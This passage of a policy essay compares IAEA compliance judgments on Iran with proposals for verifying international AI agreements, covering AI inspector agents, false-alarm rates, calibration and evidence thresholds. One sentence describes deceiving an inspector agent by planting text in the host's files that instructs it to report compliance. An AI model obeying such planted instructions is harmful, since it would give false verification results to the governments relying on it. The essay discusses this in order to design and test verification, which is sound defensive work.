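The Board has never required proof of a nuclear weapon before acting. Romania and Libya had admitted their breaches, and inspectors had found Iraq's enrichment programme. In North Korea, the Board relied on contradictory samples and the state's refusal to cooperate. In Syria, it relied on evidence that a building was very likely a reactor, and in Iran in 2025, on the state's long failure to provide explanations. If these cases share a standard for the facts, it is at least the balance of probabilities, and usually higher. The Board applies it to whichever breach is easiest to establish, often a failure to declare or cooperate, although concern about a military purpose is what makes the breach important.

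Judging a state on its cooperation is reasonable when the state controls the evidence. The serious drawback is that a finding about cooperation can be mistaken for a finding about weapons. The June 2025 resolution established that Iran had not answered questions, but it did not establish that Iran was building a bomb. A government that wanted to justify a military attack would have needed separate evidence of that.

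The Board's judgment varies most on how serious a breach is. The record suggests that members ask roughly three questions about an established breach: whether it could lead to a weapon, whether the state is now cooperating, and what consequences a noncompliance finding would have. Only the first two bear on whether the breach amounts to noncompliance. The consequences should be considered when choosing a response. When governments let them influence the finding itself, as they did with Iran between 2003 and 2005, outsiders cannot tell whether those governments doubted the facts or feared the consequences.

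### Whether a separate referral helped

Separating the determination from the referral should solve that problem. The Board can declare a breach once it is sure, and delay the referral while diplomacy could still work. This also gives the accused state a reason to cooperate in the meantime.

This worked fairly well in 2005–06. Support on the Board grew from 22 votes to 27, the delay was short, and the Council acted, although neither this process nor the sanctions that followed stopped Iran's enrichment.

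In 2025–26 the gap was almost 15 months, and support grew from 19 votes to 23. Some of that growth may reflect changes in the Board's membership. The bombing began a day after the warning, so the case provides little evidence of how a separate referral works in peacetime, but it provides more about the effects of delay. By September 2026 the agency had lost access to almost everything, the sanctions had returned, and two permanent members had rejected the whole file. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (quoted in Gauquelin and Zappei 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

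Its supporters had a different purpose. The American ambassador, speaking for the four sponsors, said it was necessary to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". That message is meant for every other state with a safeguards agreement, so a report can be useful even if the Council does nothing about Iran. But the message is weaker when other governments can see that a referral brings no penalty if a permanent member objects. Of the six states the Board has reported, only Iran after 2006 faced new sanctions as a direct result.

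An earlier referral would have met the same vetoes. But the Board could have made better use of the delay if the June 2025 resolution had listed the answers it needed, set a deadline for them, and required an automatic report if they did not arrive. Iran would have known what could still prevent a referral, and once the deadline passed, other governments could have seen that the report concerned the unanswered questions about the old sites and not the war that had started since.

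## Thresholds for agreements on AI checked by AI verifiers

The IAEA Board has worked out its standard of proof case by case because its founding texts do not set one. Negotiators of an agreement on AI could still write one into the text from the start. Most published proposals, however, cover how to gather evidence but largely leave out how to handle a dispute over it.

### What the proposals say about a suspected breach

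*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for states to locate AI chips, check that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that a safety test examined the right model. It does not cover enforcement. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods to need years of research, though inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately.

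*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, which should help catch cheating. If each detected only half of all violations, the six together would detect 98%. But if each also raised a false alarm in 1% of compliant cases, at least one would do so in about 6% of them.

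Their appendix on ambiguous findings comes closest to saying what should happen next. It lists five responses, from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Clarification | Asking the host to explain, perhaps through a standing commission |
| Focused investigation | Checking the suspicious site or team more often and more closely |
| More intrusive checks | Letting tests reveal more, or letting people read the host's records |
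| Precautionary pause | Turning off some or all of the host's AI chips during the investigation |
| Partial penalty | Imposing part of a penalty, or all of it with some probability |

Baker and colleagues attach no probability or deadline to any of these. The partial penalty is for a state that might break the rules in many small steps, each too doubtful to punish. Suppose ten incidents each have a 40% chance of being a real violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one was real is over 99%, yet none reaches a 60% threshold. A small penalty for each would make this tactic less attractive, but it would also penalise an innocent state. And if all ten incidents depend on whether the same feature of the data centre was misunderstood, the chance that any was a violation is still only 40%. One mistaken correction for geology similarly made many Soviet tests look too large.

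In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, Harack, Trager and colleagues leave the required level of certainty to political negotiation. They ask how worried a government should be if it could check 80% of a rival's computing hardware perfectly and the other 20% not at all. The answer depends partly on how long a forbidden run would take on the unchecked hardware. A run that would take three months on all the hardware would take at least 15 months on a fifth of it. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation by two-thirds, that minimum would fall to five months. A monitoring gap that is tolerable when the parties sign could therefore become dangerous two years later.

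### A design in which the verifiers check each other

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes in more detail what a disagreement between verifiers would look like. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, and presents the design as a draft for others to criticise.

In this design, devices on a data centre's cables record a fingerprint, or "hash", of all the data that passes through. Only the fingerprints leave the building, and the host keeps the data. The other state later picks fingerprints at random, and the host must feed the matching data into a sealed room of computers on the same site. The room holds at least three sets of computers: one trusted by the host, one by the other state and one by a third party. Each set repeats the original calculation and checks it against the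 rules. No result leaves the room unless the sets agree.

| What happens in the room | What it could mean | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The host cannot supply data that matches the fingerprint | The host lost, changed or hid the data | The host has failed the check |
| The repeated calculation gives a different output | A false declaration, a technical fault or an undeclared workload | An investigation |
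| The computers disagree with one another | A fault, or a dishonest machine | No result, and an investigation |

Because all the computers must agree, the host can veto any finding against it, but the disagreement itself starts an investigation. Cankaya treats the content of that investigation as partly a political question and leaves it out. The design also has to tolerate some faults, but the other state's machine could be rigged to fail, and each failure could leak one bit of secret information. The parties would therefore agree on a maximum rate of faults. A cheating host could presumably hide a few violations below that maximum.

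Checking some rules takes more than repeating a calculation. To judge whether a model's answers show a forbidden use, the computers might run an "inspector agent", an AI system that reads the records and gives a verdict. Cankaya describes one, built by Hausenloy and Li, that reads measurements such as power use and temperature to judge whether the chips are training a model or running one. It reports its verdict, its level of confidence and the signals behind them.

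Cankaya's main worry about all these checks is that an anomaly does not reveal whether cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a software error caused it. Cheats have less to fear if governments dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if governments treat each one as a violation. Cankaya calls for tests to identify the typical causes of false alarms, and for an agreed series of steps that ends by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. Some investigations end without an attribution, as the event near Lop Nur shows, so an agreement also needs a rule for those cases.

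### Who would inspect

Daley also leaves open who would rule on ambiguous evidence, but past treaties give some idea of what two rivals would accept. In April 2026, two teams analysed Uppsala University's records of 99 verification mechanisms in more than 30 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two states | Agreements among several states |
|---|---|---|
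| The parties themselves | 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| An international body | 3 of 61 (5%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also reports that international bodies carry out nine of the 13 "challenge" verifications, which follow a suspicion. International bodies account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, so they are much more likely than the parties to carry out verifications of this kind.

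An agreement between the United States and China would therefore probably begin with each side inspecting the other, the arrangement least able to resolve a split verdict. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recommend a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. They would also let certain anomalies in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, because states often fail to demand one when the suspect has a powerful ally. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing their own laboratories and build up to an international body. The data show what states were willing to sign, so they help predict the next agreement but are weak evidence of which arrangement works best.

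### The American proposal on biological weapons

One government has already proposed an AI verifier for an existing treaty. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Few details followed, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*

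The article proposes a modest version in which an AI system would check members' existing annual reports against public sources such as budgets, patents and scientific papers, and flag gaps for human analysts. It might flag a sudden fall in publications from an active laboratory, for example. The system would not decide whether anyone had broken the treaty. The state concerned would receive a notice with the reasons and have a set time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, the members would use the convention's existing consultations.

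Even this version would have uneven error rates. In 2025, 113 members submitted reports, but 74 kept theirs restricted. A system that used only public reports would scrutinise the 39 most open states most closely, and a state could trigger fewer alarms by publishing less. The article suggests a one-year voluntary trial, judged partly by how many questions it prompted and how many of those the members resolved. Such a trial could show that the system is useful, but not how often it misses a weapons programme, since nobody would know which members had one.

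Progress since then has been slow. A working group of members met in December 2025 and produced only draft reports, which recommended another working group on compliance and verification. On 7 December 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

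### Rare violations among many checks

The IAEA Board has judged a handful of cases in 35 years, while Cankaya's system would screen millions of workloads a day. Almost all of those workloads would be innocent, so even with a low false-positive rate, most alarms could be false.

Suppose one workload in 1,000 breaks the rules, and an inspector agent detects 90% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million checks, it would correctly flag 900 workloads and wrongly flag 9,990. The chance that a flagged workload broke the rules would be about 8%, just below the 10% threshold for a visit in the data-centre example. The next table shows how much this chance depends on the false-alarm rate.

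| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99% |

The easiest remedy is to check again. If a different inspector with the same error rates but independent errors also flags the workload, the chance of a violation rises from 8% to 89%. Running the same inspector twice would add little, since whatever caused an error the first time would probably cause it again.

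False alarms also weaken one of the best arguments for random sampling. A state that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once, so the other state needs to check only a small share of the work. If a fraction p of workloads breaks the rules and the other state checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of workloads violate the agreement, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, however many workloads there are in total. But this calculation assumes that checks never miss a violation, and the conclusion that one catch is enough assumes that they never raise a false alarm.

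With the inspector agent above, 3,000 checks on a fully compliant host would produce about 30 alarms. On a host that broke the rules in 0.1% of its workloads, they would produce about 33. Chance alone would often move either total by five or six, so these counts could not reliably distinguish the two hosts. Telling them apart with 95% reliability would take about 135,000 checks. It would also require knowing the agent's false-alarm rate very precisely, because the violations would raise the share of flagged workloads only from 1% to 1.09%. A host that broke the rules this rarely could hide among the false alarms even if the agent flagged violations at its usual rate.

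Whether such a small share matters depends on the rule. Cankaya estimates that a fleet of 200,000 chips could handle 17 billion requests a day. An audit that showed with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of them broke the rules would still leave room for almost five million forbidden requests a day. That could be trivial for a rule meant to prevent a secret training run, but far too many for one meant to stop anyone from getting help with a biological weapon.

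The 8% figure is also the chance that one workload broke the rules, while governments want to know whether the state did. A large training run would consist of many related workloads over several months. If they all ran in one building and the alarms clustered there, the evidence against the host could be strong even though each alarm alone was weak. An agreement should therefore define the breach as the whole run and base serious consequences on the combined evidence about it.

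### A run that ends before the dispute does

Baker and colleagues define large-scale use of AI chips as thousands of chips working for several months. If a forbidden run took three months and the first alarm came after one month, the parties would have two months to act. The OPCW took nine months to suspend Syria's rights after giving it 90 days to comply, and the IAEA Board took almost 15 months to move from a determination on Iran to a referral.

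Nuclear material also remains for inspectors to find and measure, while a finished calculation leaves little evidence unless somebody recorded it. The resulting model can be copied within hours, and no penalty can ensure that a state gives up every copy.

The test-ban treaty sets deadlines of two and four days, so faster procedures are possible. Daley wants the chips to produce evidence of what they are doing during a run, along with a rapid way to challenge it. But Harack and colleagues point out that a host may prefer delay, because old records reveal less about its current work than new ones.

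A precautionary pause gives both sides more time. A developer can normally save a half-trained model and resume later, so an innocent host loses two weeks and the use of its chips during a two-week pause, but not the work already done. The agreement could make the accuser compensate a host that turns out to have complied, which would discourage careless accusations. A pause can't stop a training run in a data centre that nobody knows about.

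### When a stated confidence can be compared with a threshold

A government can apply a 60% threshold to an inspector agent's report of "violation, 90% confident" only if the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases to which it gives a 90% chance of violation are violations. A language model produces its stated confidence in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing guarantees that the number matches how often such cases are violations.

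The parties can test an agent's calibration on cases with known answers. Suppose the agent gives a 95% chance of violation in each of 100 test cases, and the parties reject it if ten or more are compliant. They would wrongly reject a calibrated agent about 3% of the time. If the true chance of violation in such cases were 85%, they would wrongly accept the agent about 6% of the time.

If 10% of cases are violations, an agent that answers "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but it does not help the parties tell violations from compliance. They therefore need to know an agent's hit rate and false-alarm rate as well as its calibration.

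Calibration also depends on how common violations were in the test. Suppose the agent was calibrated on a test in which half the cases were violations. When it assigns a 90% probability to a violation, the odds are 9 to 1, and because the test began with even odds, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. Where violations are rarer, the same evidence implies a lower probability of violation.

| Share of violations in actual use | Real chance of a violation when the agent says 90% |
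|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

If violations made up 1% of cases, the agent would have to state at least 99.3% confidence before a government with a 60% threshold should suspend benefits. An agreement would do better to use the test results to convert the agent's stated confidence into a likelihood ratio, and let each government apply its own prior. Otherwise, if the agent had already raised its confidence because of the host's reputation, a government might also count the same suspicion twice, once in its prior and again in the agent's confidence.

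Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests should, at a minimum, reveal only a yes or a no, because a longer answer could leak the host's secrets. But a bare yes doesn't show whether the evidence was overwhelming or only just sufficient. Cankaya mentions a system that answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which takes two bits of information rather than one. Two bits could instead encode four grades of evidence, which seems worth the extra bit because a government could then tell whether to ask for a visit or suspend benefits.

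Part of the test may be secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have shown how organisations can jointly inspect a program and run it on private data from more than one of them. This could let a government test a rival's model with questions the rival never sees, so the rival cannot train the model to pass. But a rival that failed would be accused on evidence it could not examine, which was Russia's complaint about the 9M729 missile. A neutral panel could examine the questions on the rival's behalf. Harack doubts that the commercial technology used in the demonstration would withstand a determined great power.

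### Which error rates are known

Error rates are best known for the simplest checks. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors. One found at most about one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other found at most about 30. At those rates, 100,000 devices running for a year would have at most about one error or 26 errors, respectively. Repeating the devices' calculations would expose nearly all of these errors, because a random error is very unlikely to happen twice in the same place.

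Mistakes in the records are probably a more common source of false alarms. Cankaya says that to reproduce a model's output exactly, checkers need to know the type of chip, the model's exact weights (the numbers that training produces), how the work was divided among the chips, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. If the host recorded one of these wrongly, a compliant calculation could fail the check.

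Cankaya lists the precision of inspector agents and their resistance to deception as open research questions. The deception could be as simple as text in the host's files that instructs the agent to report compliance. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect many methods to be hard to protect against a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues judged their methods mainly by considering how a state might get around them. They say many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

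Ordinary tests will not supply the missing number, because a state can practise its deception on a copy of the system and wait to use it until it works reliably. The closest substitute is for each side to attack the verifier in a joint exercise. If a team tried 29 times to hide a forbidden run and failed every time, the parties could be 95% confident that the same team, using the same methods, would succeed less than 10% of the time, but they would know much less about a better team. Daley recommends that such tests have agreed assumptions about the attacker, disclosed funding, independent replication and published margins of error. This would also make it harder for opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable trick as proof that it cannot be verified.

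### The clauses an agreement would need

Five clauses would settle most of what the proposals leave open. The rules below are examples for the data-centre agreement between two rivals.

| Clause | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Tested error rates | Both verifiers take a joint blind test every six months, and the parties use the measured rates |
| A threshold for each response | Stronger evidence for harsher responses, as in the next table |
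| Burden of proof | The accuser names the site, date and rule; the host then has 72 hours to produce its records; refusal is a separate breach |
| Deadline | The investigation ends after 14 days, with one extension if the investigators can say what evidence is still to come |
| Who decides | A panel with one member from each side and one neutral member makes the finding; governments choose the harsher responses |

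Baker and colleagues note that the parties could define refusal as a breach of procedure and could also presume that it indicates a real violation. The presumption is risky because compliant hosts also have secrets to protect.

The thresholds are the hardest clause to write because the two governments will never agree on how likely the other was to cheat. They could instead agree on a nominal prior probability of cheating, for use only under the treaty, and state each threshold as the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach. With a nominal prior of 10%, the earlier thresholds convert as follows. The threshold for a pause is new, and is based on the assumption that a pause does a third as much harm to an innocent host as it prevents if the host is cheating.

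| Response | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the data centre | 10% | 1 |
| Two-week pause | 25% | 3 |
| Suspension of benefits | 60% | 13.5 |
| Exit from the agreement | 95% | 171 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means no evidence, so with these costs the parties should hold routine visits. In the data-centre example, a single alarm has a ratio of 18, which is enough for a pause or a suspension. If the other verifier finds no violation, the combined ratio falls to 1.9, which justifies a visit but not a pause. Two independent alarms have a combined ratio of 324.

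These ratios apply to whole cases. For single workloads, where perhaps one in 1,000 breaks the rules, a suspension would need a ratio of about 1,500. Negotiators who applied a whole-case threshold to single workloads would punish many innocent hosts.

The agreement should also say when the rules expire, because a limit on computation is only a proxy for a limit on dangerous abilities. Daley warns that better algorithms could let a run that complies with the limit produce the abilities it was meant to prevent. The governments would then have a firm finding of compliance but still face the danger they had tried to avoid.

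### Automatic consequences or political judgment

The best reason to make consequences automatic is that governments often fail to act on good evidence, as the unused challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest. An automatic response also removes the doubt O'Neill raises about whether a government would carry out a threat that would hurt its own interests, and it can start within hours. Smaller states would also not have to accuse a powerful one.

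AI chips could make some responses to a disputed finding automatic. Harack and colleagues discuss chips that need remote permission to run at full power. If that permission expired every month unless both governments renewed it, the accused's chips would lose full power whenever the two disagreed. If it continued unless both agreed to withdraw it, the accused could keep full power by refusing to agree. A default setting in the chips' software could therefore determine which side bears the burden of proof.

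An automatic penalty could do great harm by mistake, because the same chips may be used for both hospital software and a suspect training run. It also gives the accuser a reason to build a verifier that reports violations too readily, and gives an outsider who wants the agreement to fail a reason to break into the verifier and cause false alarms. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification devices that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

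People can also consider factors that error rates don't measure, such as whether a leader is about to change course or whether a penalty would start a war. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review opposes letting AI decide on compliance at all. But human judgment has a mixed record in these disputes, as shown by Reagan's finding of a "likely" violation and the IAEA Board's delay over Iran before 2005.

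Whether a response can be automatic should depend on how much harm it would do to an innocent state. Demands for records, extra checks and visits do little harm, so they can be automatic. Sanctions and withdrawal from the agreement need a decision by people who will be held accountable for it.

The pause is the difficult case because it is urgent and expensive. One solution is to start it automatically once the evidence reaches the agreed ratio, and end it after 14 days unless the panel votes to extend it. A deadlocked panel then could not keep an innocent host's chips switched off indefinitely, or let a suspect run continue while its members argued about whether to investigate.
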